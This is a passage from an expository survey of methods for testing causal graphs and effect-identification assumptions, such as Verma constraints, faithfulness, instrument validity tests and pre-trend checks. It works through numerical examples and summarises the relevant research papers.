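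No independence test can check the missing arrow from A to D. The path A → B → C → D is open unless the analyst conditions on B or C. Conditioning on either one opens the other path, A → B ← U → D, because B is a collider on that path and C is an effect of B.

The constraint comes from writing the distribution of the records in two ways. According to the graph,

P(a, b, c, d) = P(a) P(c | b) Σ_u P(u) P(b | a, u) P(d | c, u).

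The rules of probability alone give

P(a, b, c, d) = P(a) P(b | a) P(c | a, b) P(d | a, b, c).

In this graph B d-separates A from C, so P(c | a, b) equals P(c | b). Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling the factors they share, provided these are not zero, leaves

P(b | a) P(d | a, b, c) = Σ_u P(u) P(b | a, u) P(d | c, u).

Now add up both sides over the values of B. On the right, P(b | a, u) adds up to 1 for each u and drops out:

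Σ_b P(b | a) P(d | a, b, c) = Σ_u P(u) P(d | c, u).

If the graph is right, the left-hand side must be the same for every value of a, because the right-hand side does not contain a. An analyst can check this from the records, since the left-hand side contains only measured variables. The graph also implies that this sum equals the frequency of D that would result from intervening to set C.

Suppose half the population has the predisposition. Only predisposed people smoke where cigarettes are expensive, but where cigarettes are cheap, half of the predisposed people and half of the others smoke. 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have tar, and people develop the disease if they have both tar and the predisposition.

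| | Expensive cigarettes | Cheap cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Share who smoke | 50% | 50% |
| Disease among smokers with tar | 100% | 50% |
| Disease among non-smokers with tar | 0% | 50% |
| Disease among everyone with tar | 80% | 50% |
| Verma sum for people with tar | 50% | 50% |

Price and disease are related among people with tar, and also among smokers with tar, but the Verma sums are equal. If high prices also affected disease directly, for instance by leaving smokers less money for food, the sums would generally differ.

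In *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, Tian and Pearl (2002) gave a systematic procedure for finding constraints of this type, which they call functional constraints. Researchers could already find the independencies using d-separation, but they had no general method for finding the other constraints. Tian and Pearl could not establish whether their procedure finds every functional constraint. The nested Markov model, a later description of hidden-variable graphs, preserves every equality constraint. Some graphs also imply inequalities, such as the instrumental inequality.

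### Testing the front-door assumptions

One use of Verma constraints is to test a method for estimating effects when a hidden variable influences both treatment and outcome. The front-door method needs a mediator, here tar, that satisfies two conditions. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the mediator, and no hidden variable may influence both treatment and mediator or both mediator and outcome. Writing t for smoking, m for tar and y for disease, the effect is then

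P(y | do(t)) = Σ_m P(m | t) Σ_t′ P(t′) P(y | t′, m).

If half the people in the example face expensive cigarettes and half face cheap ones, 60% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers develop the disease. The front-door formula gives a disease rate of 40% if everyone smoked and 10% if no one did, which is correct in this model.

Critics often find the two conditions implausible, and records of smoking, tar and disease alone are not enough to test them, because the front-door graph places no restriction on those three variables. *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (Bhattacharya and Nabi, 2022) shows that a fourth variable, called an anchor, can make a test possible. The anchor must not be an effect of the treatment. It must be related to the treatment, and to the outcome among people with the same treatment and mediator. The price of cigarettes qualifies in the example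 above. Bhattacharya and Nabi suggest a history of hypertension as an anchor for a study in which smoking causes heart disease through hypertension.

If the Verma constraint between anchor and outcome holds, no chain of hidden common causes connects the treatment to anything it directly affects. The treatment's effect can then be identified with a generalised version of the front-door formula. The proof of this result assumes that the mediator really does mediate and that no equality in the data arises by coincidence. Without the second assumption, a satisfied constraint would only mean that the test had not refuted the front-door graph.

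### From 76,580 implications to ten tests

Even a modest graph can imply thousands of independencies, but most are redundant. For example, if Y is independent of Z and W together, it is also independent of Z alone. When a graph has no hidden variables, it is enough to test whether each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. These independencies, one per variable, imply all the others.

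The list fails when some of the direct causes are hidden. In *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies*, Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues (2024) instead condition on a larger set of measured variables. They group the variable in question with those connected to it by hidden common causes, then condition on the rest of the group and on all of the group's direct causes. In one of their examples, a hidden factor influences two signalling molecules in a cell, PIP2 and PIP3. The ordinary rule would condition on the molecule Plcg alone and wrongly require PIP2 to be independent of PIP3. The new rule conditions on both Plcg and PIP3, and requires only that PIP2 be independent of two other molecules, Akt and PKA.

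A variable can belong to several such groups, each with its own test. For n variables, the number of tests grows at most in proportion to n × 2^s, where s is the size of the largest set of variables connected by hidden common causes. The full list of independencies can grow like 4^n. The algorithm, ListCI, also limits the wait between one test and the next to a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Jeong and colleagues compared it with listing every independence and with a brute-force search for an equivalent short list, stopping any run after an hour:

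| Network | Measured variables | Every independence | Brute-force short list | ListCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 3 min 49 s | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Mildew | 35 | over 1 hour | 4 min 10 s | under 1 s |
| Win95pts | 76 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 2 s |
| Water, 20% of variables hidden | 26 | over 1 hour | 13 min 22 s | 1 s |
| Hailfinder, 20% of variables hidden | 45 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 6 min 6 s |

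ListCI can still be slow if the list itself is long, and it ran out of time on some graphs with about 70 variables.

Jeong and colleagues also tested a graph that researchers often treat as correct when they evaluate causal discovery algorithms, which infer causal graphs from data. Experts drew the graph to describe signalling among 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, and the observational data cover 853 cells. The graph implies 76,580 independencies, but ten tests cover them all. Three of the ten gave p-values below 0.05 (0.036, 0.002 and less than 0.001), so the team suggests that the graph may need revision.

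### Why a passed test is weak evidence

A test can miss a sizeable error in the graph. If high body mass raised the chance of high cholesterol by three percentage points within each diet group, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this about one time in six with 1,000 records and about nine times in ten with 10,000. An analyst who reports only that the graph passed leaves out how large an error the test could have detected.

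Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If a graph is correct, ten separate tests at the 5% level have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and testing all 76,580 implications of the protein graph would produce about 3,800 on average. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, which makes real errors harder to detect. Dividing 5% by the number of tests gives a threshold of 0.5% for the ten protein tests, at which two of the three failures remain.

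Both calculations rely on a test at the 5% level raising false alarms at most 5% of the time. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no useful test can guarantee this when the conditioning variable is continuous. A test is valid if it rejects independence with probability at most 5% whenever two variables are independent given the third. They show that every valid test also rejects with probability at most 5% when the variables are dependent given the third, regardless of the form of the dependence or the sample size. A valid test therefore has no more power against any alternative than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

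This is difficult because exact values of a continuous variable never repeat. Suppose cholesterol is related to body mass among people of the same age. In a rival model, the distant decimals of each person's age encode their body mass. People of exactly the same age then have the same body mass, so cholesterol cannot be related to body mass among them. The two models can produce nearly identical samples. A test could look for one particular code, but it couldn't rule out the infinitely many others.

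Analysts rule out implausible rival models like this one by assuming that averages change smoothly with age. Shah and Peters base a test on an assumption of this type. Their test uses any regression method to predict each of the two variables from the third, then measures whether the prediction errors are correlated. It controls false alarms if the regressions are accurate enough: roughly, if the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. It cannot detect a relation that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

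The theorem applies to many real graphs, but not to the diet example, because X takes only two values and an analyst can test each diet group separately. An analyst can verify from data that two variables are related, but needs a further assumption to verify that they are related given a continuous variable. A failed test therefore means that the graph or at least one of the assumptions behind the test is wrong.

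### Faithfulness

A researcher can refute a graph without assuming faithfulness, but needs it to infer a missing arrow from an independence. A numerical example shows how it can fail. Let E be exercise, F food intake and W weight, each measured from its average, with

F = 0.8E + noise,  W = 0.5F − 0.4E + noise,

where the two noise terms and E are independent bell curves with variance 1. One more unit of exercise raises weight by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through food intake and lowers it by 0.4 directly. The effects cancel, and exercise and weight are independent even though exercise affects weight in two ways.

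These data also fit a model in which weight is independent of exercise, has variance 1.25 and affects food intake:

F = 0.8E + 0.4W + noise,

where the noise now has variance 0.8. In this model the graph is E → F ← W, which implies the independence without any coincidence. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would choose it and conclude that eating more has no effect on weight. In the true model, eating one unit more raises weight by 0.5. No amount of observational data on the three variables would reveal the mistake, because the two models give exactly the same distribution.

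The standard defence of faithfulness is that such cancellations have probability zero, because the direct effect here would have to equal exactly −0.8 × 0.5. This argument is weaker for self-regulating systems. For example, a good thermostat makes indoor temperature almost unrelated to outdoor temperature by adjusting the heating to offset the weather.

Near-cancellations cause a more general problem. If the direct effect in the example were −0.38, faithfulness would hold, but the correlation between exercise and weight would be only 0.018. A test would need about 25,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Uhler and colleagues calculated how common such cases are in linear models with bell-curve noise. They drew coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 and counted a model as nearly unfaithful if some relation that the graph allows had a partial correlation (the correlation left after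 adjusting for other variables) no larger than a threshold λ. For three shapes of graph they derived lower bounds on the share of such models, and for random graphs they ran simulations. With ten variables, their results give:

| Graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one path between any two variables | at least 61% | at least 9% | at least 1% |
| Single loop, ignoring arrow directions | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4% |
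| One cause and one effect, connected through eight intermediates | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | at least 64% |
| Random graph, two neighbours per variable on average | nearly 100% | about 90% | about 70% |

An analyst with 10,000 records cannot reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero, so even in a sparse ten-variable graph, they should usually expect at least one dependence that looks like an independence. Excluding weak arrows makes these near-violations much rarer in trees, where effects along different paths cannot cancel, but hardly any rarer when many paths connect the same two variables. The percentages assume that coefficients are uniformly distributed. Uhler and colleagues note that a distribution with more weight near zero would make near-violations more common, and one with more weight near −1 and 1 would make them rarer.

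These results matter most for the PC algorithm, a widely used discovery method. It starts with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection whenever it finds a set of variables that makes the pair independent when conditioned on. Knowing the order in which the variables can affect one another avoids much of the problem. If a researcher knows that exercise comes before food intake, that food intake comes before weight, and that there are no hidden common causes, regressing weight on the other two variables recovers the coefficients 0.5 and −0.4 despite the cancellation.

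### Which violations data can reveal

Data can reveal some failures of faithfulness. Uhler and colleagues report that Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes distinguished two parts of faithfulness in 2008. Adjacency-faithfulness requires two variables joined by an arrow to remain related whatever the analyst conditions on. Orientation-faithfulness applies to three variables, X, M and Y, where M is joined to both X and Y but X and Y are not joined to each other. It requires X and Y to be related given any set of other variables that does not d-separate them.

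If adjacency-faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes, failures of orientation-faithfulness can be detected from the data. Suppose X and Y are both adjacent to M but not to each other. If M is a collider, X and Y should be independent only conditional on sets that exclude M, and if M is not a collider, only conditional on sets that include it. If the data contain independencies of both kinds, no faithful graph can account for them.

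For example, suppose a medicine comes in four versions that combine a colour with a dose. The factory (X) determines the colour, the dose is random, and recovery (Y) depends only on the dose. The version (M) then depends on the factory and affects recovery, but factory and recovery are independent, both overall and among people who took the same version. The PC algorithm could wrongly identify M as a collider. A more cautious variant checks for both independences and, if it finds them, leaves the edges around M undirected.

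The exercise example violates adjacency-faithfulness because an arrow joins exercise to weight but the two are independent. This violation is undetectable from the data because a different graph fits them faithfully. Near-violations also remain a problem when orientation-faithfulness is dropped. In the simulations of ten-variable graphs, relations between joined variables were too weak to detect nearly as often as relations in general.

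### Comparing a graph with relabelled copies

Real data sets rarely satisfy every independence that a graph implies, so researchers need a way to judge how many violations to tolerate. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) compare a graph with copies of itself in which the variable names are shuffled. Each copy has the same shape and implies the same number of independencies, but about different variables. Their main measure is the share of shuffled copies that violate no more independencies than the original. If that share is above 5%, the graph does not fit significantly better than a random assignment of names, and they count it as falsified.

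The verdict is meaningful only if shuffling the names usually changes what the graph implies, so a separate measure gives the share of shuffled copies that are equivalent to the original. In the diet graph, two of the six ways to assign the names keep X in the middle, so a third of the copies are equivalent. That share is above 5%, so the graph could never beat a 5% threshold and this method cannot test it.

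Eulig and colleagues simulated data from random graphs with 10 to 30 variables, using 1,000 observations and 1,000 random relabellings for each graph. On average, the true graph did better than its relabelled versions at the 1% level in every setting. They also simulated experts who knew the true arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. The method falsified the graphs of experts who knew 60% of the variables or fewer.

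They then tested three real data sets with graphs that researchers broadly accept or have good reason to believe:

| Data | Variables | Implied independencies violated | Share of shuffled copies that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein signalling | 11 | 8% | 3.1% |
| Car fuel consumption | 6 | 50% | about 0% |
| Delays in a cloud computing system | 39 | 22% | about 0% |

The fuel consumption graph shows that the comparison is useful but lenient. Half of the graph's implications failed, yet it passed because almost every relabelled copy did worse. The protein graph also passed, although Jeong and colleagues found three failures in ten tests of a slightly different version with 16 arrows instead of 19. These results are compatible because a graph can fit much better than chance and still contain errors. Eulig and colleagues concede that their baseline may seem easy to beat, but two of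 the three discovery algorithms they tried on the protein data did not beat it.

If an algorithm chose a graph because it matched certain independencies in the data, finding those independencies again in the same data adds no support for the graph.

### Comparing an algorithm with itself

*Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara et al., 2024) tests learned graphs by running the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables. If the algorithm's assumptions hold and the sample is large enough, the resulting graphs should all be consistent with one larger graph. Contradictions between them indicate that an assumption is false or the sample is too small.

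Suppose that X and Z₁ independently cause Y, and that Z₂ causes X. Suppose also that Z₂ and Y happen to be unrelated, as the factory and recovery were in the medicine example. Run on only X, Y and Z₁, the PC algorithm finds that X and Z₁ are unrelated and infers X → Y ← Z₁. Run on only X, Y and Z₂, it finds that Y and Z₂ are unrelated and infers Y → X ← Z₂. X affects Y in the first graph, but Y affects X in the second. Collecting more records would not remove this contradiction, because both independencies are real.

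Faller and colleagues turned this idea into a score, which is the share of variable pairs with conflicting graphs among those for which the algorithm infers a definite effect. They calculated it for the RCD algorithm on 100 simulated data sets that satisfied RCD's assumptions, and compared it with the number of arrows that RCD got wrong. The correlation was 0.52 after they adjusted for how densely connected the true graphs were. They also used the score to choose between two settings of RCD. This led them to the setting with the more accurate graph for 68% of the data sets and the less accurate one for 28%, with ties in the rest.

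A correlation of 0.52 leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and Faller and colleagues don't say what score is good enough. An algorithm can also be perfectly consistent but useless. One of their example algorithms ranks the variables by how unpredictable each one is, draws every arrow from a less to a more unpredictable variable, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never contradict one another because they identify no effects. An algorithm may also find the correct graph for the full set of variables but contradict itself on a subset. The test would then count against the algorithm's assumptions, even though the full graph was correct.

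## Testing the assumptions behind effect estimates with observational data

Many researchers want only to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome. They rely on a few standard assumptions to do this and never draw or test a whole causal graph. Observational data can check some of these assumptions much more thoroughly than others.

### Overlap

An analyst who adjusts for background characteristics compares treated and untreated people who share them, such as people with the same education who did and did not enrol in a job-training programme. Overlap, or common support, is the assumption that people with any given characteristics had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If nobody with a doctorate ever enrols, the records contain no evidence about how the programme would affect them.

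Overlap involves only the treatment and the measured characteristics, so an analyst can examine it directly. If the characteristics fall into a few categories, the analyst can count the treated and untreated people in each. Finding one person with a doctorate who enrolled and one who didn't is enough to verify overlap for people with doctorates, because it shows that both are possible. Refuting overlap is harder, because even if none of 300 people with doctorates enrolled, their chance of enrolling could still be as high as 1%.

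Counting the people in each group is impractical when there are many characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics have over a million combinations, so most groups would be empty in an ordinary data set. Analysts instead use a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of treatment, known as the propensity score, and look for scores near 0 or 1. The reliability of this check depends on the model. Each characteristic an analyst adds may remove some confounding but leaves fewer people to compare.

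*Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data* (Huber and Kueck, 2022) points out that where overlap fails, the data can still identify effects for people who do have counterparts in the other treatment group. If everyone else is dropped, though, the result no longer describes the whole population.

### Unconfoundedness has no test of its own

Even with perfect overlap, the people an analyst compares may differ in ways nobody measured. Geraldo Bastías sets out what can go wrong, using the effect of college on income. Let p be the share of people who went to college. The difference in average income between graduates and non-graduates equals the average effect of college plus two bias terms:

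(1 − p) × (graduates' income with college − non-graduates' income with college)

p × (graduates' income without college − non-graduates' income without college)

Each term contains an average that nobody can observe. One is what non-graduates would have earned with college, and the other is what graduates would have earned without it. An analyst can always make both terms zero by supposing that non-graduates would have earned the same on average with college as graduates do, and that graduates would have earned the same on average without it as non-graduates do. The same suppositions can be made within each group of people who share the same measured characteristics. Unconfoundedness is therefore compatible with every possible data set on characteristics, treatment and outcome, so software that runs automated refutation tests on those variables alone cannot rule it out.

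A randomised trial would supply the missing comparison, but researchers often use observational data because they have no trial. A test then requires another variable and an assumption about how it relates to the others in the causal model.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, or a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. Researchers choose one that they expect the hidden confounder to influence too.

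Suppose elderly people who get a flu vaccination die less often during the flu season than those who don't. The vaccine may be working, or frail people may be less likely to get vaccinated. Deaths in the weeks before flu circulates can serve as a negative control, since there is no flu yet for the vaccine to prevent. If a quarter of vaccinated people and three quarters of unvaccinated people are frail, and 4% of frail people and 1% of others die in those weeks, the death rates will be 1.75% among the vaccinated and 3.25% among the unvaccinated. A gap that large before the season starts shows that the groups were not comparable.

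This reasoning holds only if the vaccine doesn't affect early deaths in some other way. If it did, it could cause a gap even without confounding. A researcher who takes the absence of a gap as support for unconfoundedness must also assume that any important confounder would affect early deaths. Frailty would, but other factors might not. For example, people who live with small children may be more likely both to catch flu and to get vaccinated. That would bias the comparison during the flu season without causing a gap in the weeks before it.

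### A suspected instrument

Huber and Kueck's test uses a possible instrument without assuming that it is valid. Suppose half of all jobseekers are highly motivated, and an employment office sends a letter about its training programme to a random half of all jobseekers. People enrol if they get the letter or are motivated. The programme has no effect, and only motivated people find work.

Everyone who enrolled without a letter must be motivated, so they all find work. Among those who enrolled after getting a letter, only half are motivated, so only half find work. The letter therefore predicts employment among enrolled people, and an analyst can see this in the records even though nobody measured motivation. In graph terms, enrolment is a collider between the letter and motivation, and looking only at enrolled people opens the path between the two.

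The letter would also predict employment among enrolled people if it helped them in some other way, for instance by listing vacancies. Huber and Kueck prove that, under their assumptions, the suspected instrument is independent of the outcome among people with the same treatment and characteristics if and only if the treatment is unconfounded and the instrument is valid. A valid instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment and shares no hidden cause with the outcome.

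The proof assumes that the outcome does not affect the other variables, and that the treatment does not affect the instrument or the characteristics. The order of events often guarantees both. The proof also assumes faithfulness and a relationship between the instrument and the treatment, but only the relationship can be checked in the data. Suppose the letter did list vacancies, and every unmotivated person who got one found work that way. Everyone who enrolled would then find work, with or without a letter, so the test would pass. Nobody else would find work, so the programme would look perfectly effective even though it did nothing.

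Huber and Kueck simulated data with 50 background characteristics to see how often the test rejects at the 10% level. One version averages the difference in outcomes between people with and without the instrument, and the other averages the square of that difference. The table gives the share of simulated data sets that each version rejected:

| What is wrong | Average difference, 1,000 people | Average difference, 4,000 people | Squared difference, 1,000 people | Squared difference, 4,000 people |
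|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.1% | 13.5% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Hidden confounder | 65.7% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Instrument affects outcome directly | 100% | 100% | 18.6% | 100% |
| Hidden confounder whose influence averages out across people | 13.9% | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that when the hidden confounder raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others, the average difference stays near zero, so the first version almost never detects the confounder.

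Huber and Kueck also applied the test to 1980 US census records of 143,410 married mothers. The treatment was having a third child, and the outcome was weeks worked per year. The suspected instrument was whether the first two children were of the same sex, since parents who want both a boy and a girl are more likely to have a third child if the first two are of the same sex. Both versions of the test rejected the tested assumptions. Perhaps the mothers with three children differed from the rest in unmeasured ways. Two children of the same sex may also be cheaper to raise, for instance because they can share clothes, which could affect how much their mother works. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

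A researcher who is already sure of one condition can use the same comparison to test the other. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2024), in *Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models*, mention programmes that admit everyone above a cutoff score. The score alone decides who is treated, so no hidden factor can confound the treatment once the analyst accounts for the score. The comparison then tests whether the score is a valid instrument. The paper also extends the joint test to two successive treatments, each with its own suspected instrument. In Slovak records of jobseekers who could enter a graduate work placement and then a subsidised job, the test did not reject these conditions.

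A result like the Slovak one may only mean that the violation was too small to detect. Huber and Kueck suggest making a large violation the null hypothesis instead. Rejecting it then rules out any dependence between the instrument and the outcome that is larger than a chosen size. Concluding that any confounding is small still requires an assumption like faithfulness.

### Data from several settings

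Records from different places or periods can play the same role as a suspected instrument. Suppose that in each of two towns half the jobseekers are motivated, that 80% of motivated people and 40% of others find work, and that a training programme does nothing. In the first town only motivated people enrol, while the second town fills its places by lottery. The shares who find work are then:

| | Enrolled | Not enrolled |
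|---|---|---|
| First town | 80% | 40% |
| Second town | 60% | 60% |

If enrolment were unconfounded in both towns, the two numbers in each column would match. The mismatch shows that enrolment is confounded in at least one town, and an analyst can detect this without knowing how either town chose its participants.

The extra assumption is that the outcome arises in the same way in every setting, so people with the same characteristics and treatment have the same chance of finding work in either town. If one town had more jobs, the columns would differ even without confounding. The settings must also differ in who gets treated. If both towns enrolled only motivated people, both would show 80% and 40%, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the programme works even if it does nothing.

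Huber and colleagues cite a 2015 method by Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen that uses instruments in a related way to search for the variables that directly influence an outcome. The method can reject candidate variables whose relation to the outcome is confounded.

### The instrumental inequality

Researchers who doubt unconfoundedness often estimate the effect from an instrument instead. Data can verify that the instrument shifts the treatment. Economists long regarded its validity as untestable, but Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, derived a test. For every value x of the treatment, a valid instrument Z must satisfy

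Σ_y max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1.

To apply it, an analyst fixes a treatment value. For each outcome, they find the instrument value at which that combination of treatment and outcome is most common, and record its share at that instrument value. These shares must add up to no more than 1.

Suppose a clinic offers a drug to some patients and not to others, but patients can get the drug elsewhere or turn the offer down:

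| | No drug, still ill | No drug, recovers | Drug, still ill | Drug, recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Offered | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For patients without the drug, the largest shares are 0.7 for staying ill and 0.6 for recovering. They add up to 1.3, so the offer is not a valid instrument.

If the offer affects recovery only through the drug, each patient's outcome without the drug is the same whether or not the clinic makes an offer. The first row shows that at least 70% of patients would stay ill without the drug, and the second shows that at least 60% would recover without it. If the offer is also unrelated to patients' health, both rows describe the same population. Nobody can belong to both groups, so together they would make up at least 130% of that population, which is impossible.

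The design of a study may show which condition failed when a violation alone does not. If the clinic made its offers at random, the offer must affect recovery directly, perhaps because patients who receive it also get more attention. If a placebo rules out any direct effect, the patients who received offers must have had different prospects from those who did not.

Passing the test proves much less. Suppose the drug does nothing, but the attention that comes with the offer raises recovery from 40% to 60%. Suppose also that 20% of patients take the drug without an offer and 60% with one, regardless of their health:

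| | No drug, still ill | No drug, recovers | Drug, still ill | Drug, recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Offered | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The largest shares add up to 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80 without the drug and 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60 with it, so the offer passes the test. The usual estimate divides the offer's effect on recovery by its effect on taking the drug. That gives 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, so the drug appears to raise recovery by 50 percentage points among patients who take it because of the offer.

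The test becomes stricter if we assume monotonicity, which here means that an offer never discourages anyone from taking the drug. Everyone who takes the drug without an offer would then also take it with one, so the share who take it and recover must be at least as high among patients with an offer as among those without. The same is true of the share who take it and stay ill. In this example both shares are higher with an offer, and the matching conditions for patients who don't take the drug also hold, so the invalid instrument passes the stricter test too.

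Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, cites a proof that Pearl's inequality is the sharpest possible test of instrument validity when the treatment and instrument are both binary. Any data that satisfy the inequality could have come from a valid instrument.

### Instruments for a continuous treatment

The counting argument relies on some people taking exactly the same treatment under different values of the instrument. If 70% of patients go without a drug when it isn't offered and 60% when it is, at least 30% would go without it either way. With a continuous treatment such as a dose, however, the offer might slightly change everyone's dose. A patient's exact dose and hidden traits together could then reveal whether they had an offer, so a direct effect of the offer on the outcome would look just like an erratic effect of the exact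 dose.

Pearl conjectured in 1995 that an instrument's validity has no testable implications when the treatment is continuous, and Gunsilius proved it. Without further assumptions, no test can detect an invalid instrument with a higher probability than its false alarm rate, even with unlimited data. Shah and Peters found a similar problem with testing conditional independence, where information could also be hidden in distant decimal places, and the remedy is similar. Some invalid instruments become detectable if small changes in the instrument and the treatment have only small effects, or if their effects always go in one direction. Gunsilius expects practical tests that use only these assumptions to have little power.

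More specific models allow more testing of whether an instrument is valid. In *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) assume that hidden factors add to the outcome rather than interacting with the treatment. They derive a condition that valid instruments satisfy and, under additional assumptions, every invalid instrument violates. Assuming linearity alone is not enough to detect invalid instruments. Pearl shows that if the instrument, treatment and outcome follow a joint normal distribution, a linear model with a valid instrument fits any correlations among them, as long as the instrument and treatment are correlated.

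Researchers who group the doses into "low" and "high" before applying Pearl's inequality could reject an instrument that was valid for the exact dose. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Sun, 2020) shows that merging treatment levels can make a valid instrument invalid. For example, if an offer moves someone from a very low dose to a fairly low one and they recover as a result, the offer has changed the outcome while the recorded treatment stayed "low".

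### Instruments that agree with each other

A researcher who has two instruments for the same treatment can run an over-identification test by comparing the estimates they give. Chen, in *Identification and Overidentification of Linear Structural Equation Models*, defines an effect as over-identified if it can be calculated by different formulas from at least two distinct sets of assumptions, each sufficient and containing no unnecessary assumption. If all the assumptions hold, the formulas must give the same answer, so a difference beyond sampling error is evidence that at least one assumption is false.

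Suppose a year of college raises everyone's wages by 5%. Living near a college adds half a year of college on average, and low tuition fees add a fifth of a year. If both are valid instruments, living near a college raises wages by 2.5% and low fees raise them by 1%. Dividing each wage effect by the matching effect on schooling gives 5% both times.

But colleges and low fees may both be more common in prosperous regions. Suppose this prosperity adds 2.5% to the wages of people near colleges and 1% to the wages of people with low fees. The wage differences are then 5% and 2%, and the estimates are 5%/0.5 = 10% and 2%/0.2 = 10%. Both estimates are wrong, but they agree exactly because each bias is in the same proportion to the instrument's effect on schooling. An over-identification test is therefore most informative when the instruments would likely fail for different reasons.

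Disagreement between the estimates is also ambiguous, because the test assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If it doesn't, two valid instruments could give different estimates, since each estimates the effect for the people whose treatment it changes, and those may be different people. For example, living near a college might mainly influence students who want to live at home, and low fees might mainly influence students with little money.

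### Trends before the treatment

Difference-in-differences estimates an effect by comparing how much treated and untreated groups change over time. The groups can differ beforehand, as long as they would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, an assumption called parallel trends. *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. If divorces rose from 4 to 6 per thousand people in states that changed the law and from 3 to 4.5 in states that did not, the estimated effect would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 per thousand. Here, parallel trends means that divorces in the reforming states would also have risen by 1.5 per thousand without the law.

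Whether the parallel trends assumption holds depends on the scale. The rate grew by half in both groups, so an analyst who assumed parallel percentage changes would conclude that the law had no effect. Since the groups started from different levels, they could not have had parallel trends on both the absolute and percentage scales while rates were rising.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers check whether the groups' outcomes moved in parallel before it. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) found 70 papers with plots of this check in three economics journals between 2014 and mid-2018, and studied the 12 that had usable data and met some other criteria. None of the 12 discussed how steep a difference in trends the data could rule out.

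For each paper, Roth calculated how large a constant difference in trends would need to be for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. The resulting bias was often about as large as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. In the most extreme case, a difference that the test would miss half the time produced a bias larger than the estimated effect, and a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

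A simple case with one period before the treatment and one after shows why the test is weak. Both periods are measured against the same baseline period, with the same amount of noise, so a steady trend moves both estimates equally far from zero. If the treatment does nothing and the test detects the trend half the time, researchers will also wrongly find a significant effect half the time, ten times as often as they should with a 5% test.

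Selecting studies that pass a test for parallel trends before treatment can increase bias. Suppose the treated group is on a rising trend, so its earlier estimate should be below zero. Such a study is more likely to pass if the treated group's baseline happens to be unusually low, because that brings the earlier estimate closer to zero. The same low baseline makes the later estimate too high. If the noise is independent from one period to the next, the bias in this case is 1.96 standard errors across all studies and 2.36 among those that pass. In Roth's simulations, selection more than doubled the bias in some cases. When trends are parallel, selection introduces no bias.

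Abadie and colleagues reply that researchers don't know in advance which studies are flawed, and that a test removes some of the flawed ones. Suppose half of all studies have the diverging trends just described, and the test rejects half of those and 5% of the rest. Flawed studies then make up about 34% of those that pass, and the average bias falls from 0.98 to 0.81 standard errors. More generally, if a share θ of studies is flawed, a test with 50% power and few false alarms reduces average bias when the flawed studies that pass are less than 2 − θ times as biased as flawed studies overall. Roth derives a similar trade-off, so the disagreement is mainly about how common flawed studies are and how well the tests work.

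Making the tests accurate is difficult. When Abadie and colleagues simulated data like the divorce records, a standard test that should have rejected 5% of sound studies rejected 14.6%. An alternative test rejected 4.9%, but it detected only 31% of the flawed studies, compared with 50% for the standard test.

Even a perfect test of earlier trends would cover only the period before the policy change. In lecture slides, Roth gives the example of a state that raises its minimum wage and reforms unemployment insurance at the same time. Even if the state's earlier trend matched other states' exactly, the comparison would still attribute the effects of both policies to one of them.

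*In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) makes the link between past and future explicit. It assumes that if the earlier differences in trends are below a level chosen in advance, the later ones will be no larger. The researcher first tests whether the earlier differences are small enough, and stops if they aren't. If they are, the researcher reports a confidence interval wide enough to allow for later differences of the same size. In large samples, this interval remains valid even though it is reported only when the test is passed.

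One application of the test examined a reform in Vietnam that abolished elected district councils in some provinces. Before the reform, trends in the presence of agricultural support centres differed so much between these provinces and the others that no estimate was reported. Cultural programmes and tap water passed the test, with intervals that were wider than usual and included zero. No data can test the assumption that links earlier trends to later ones, but it is explicit, so readers can dispute it.

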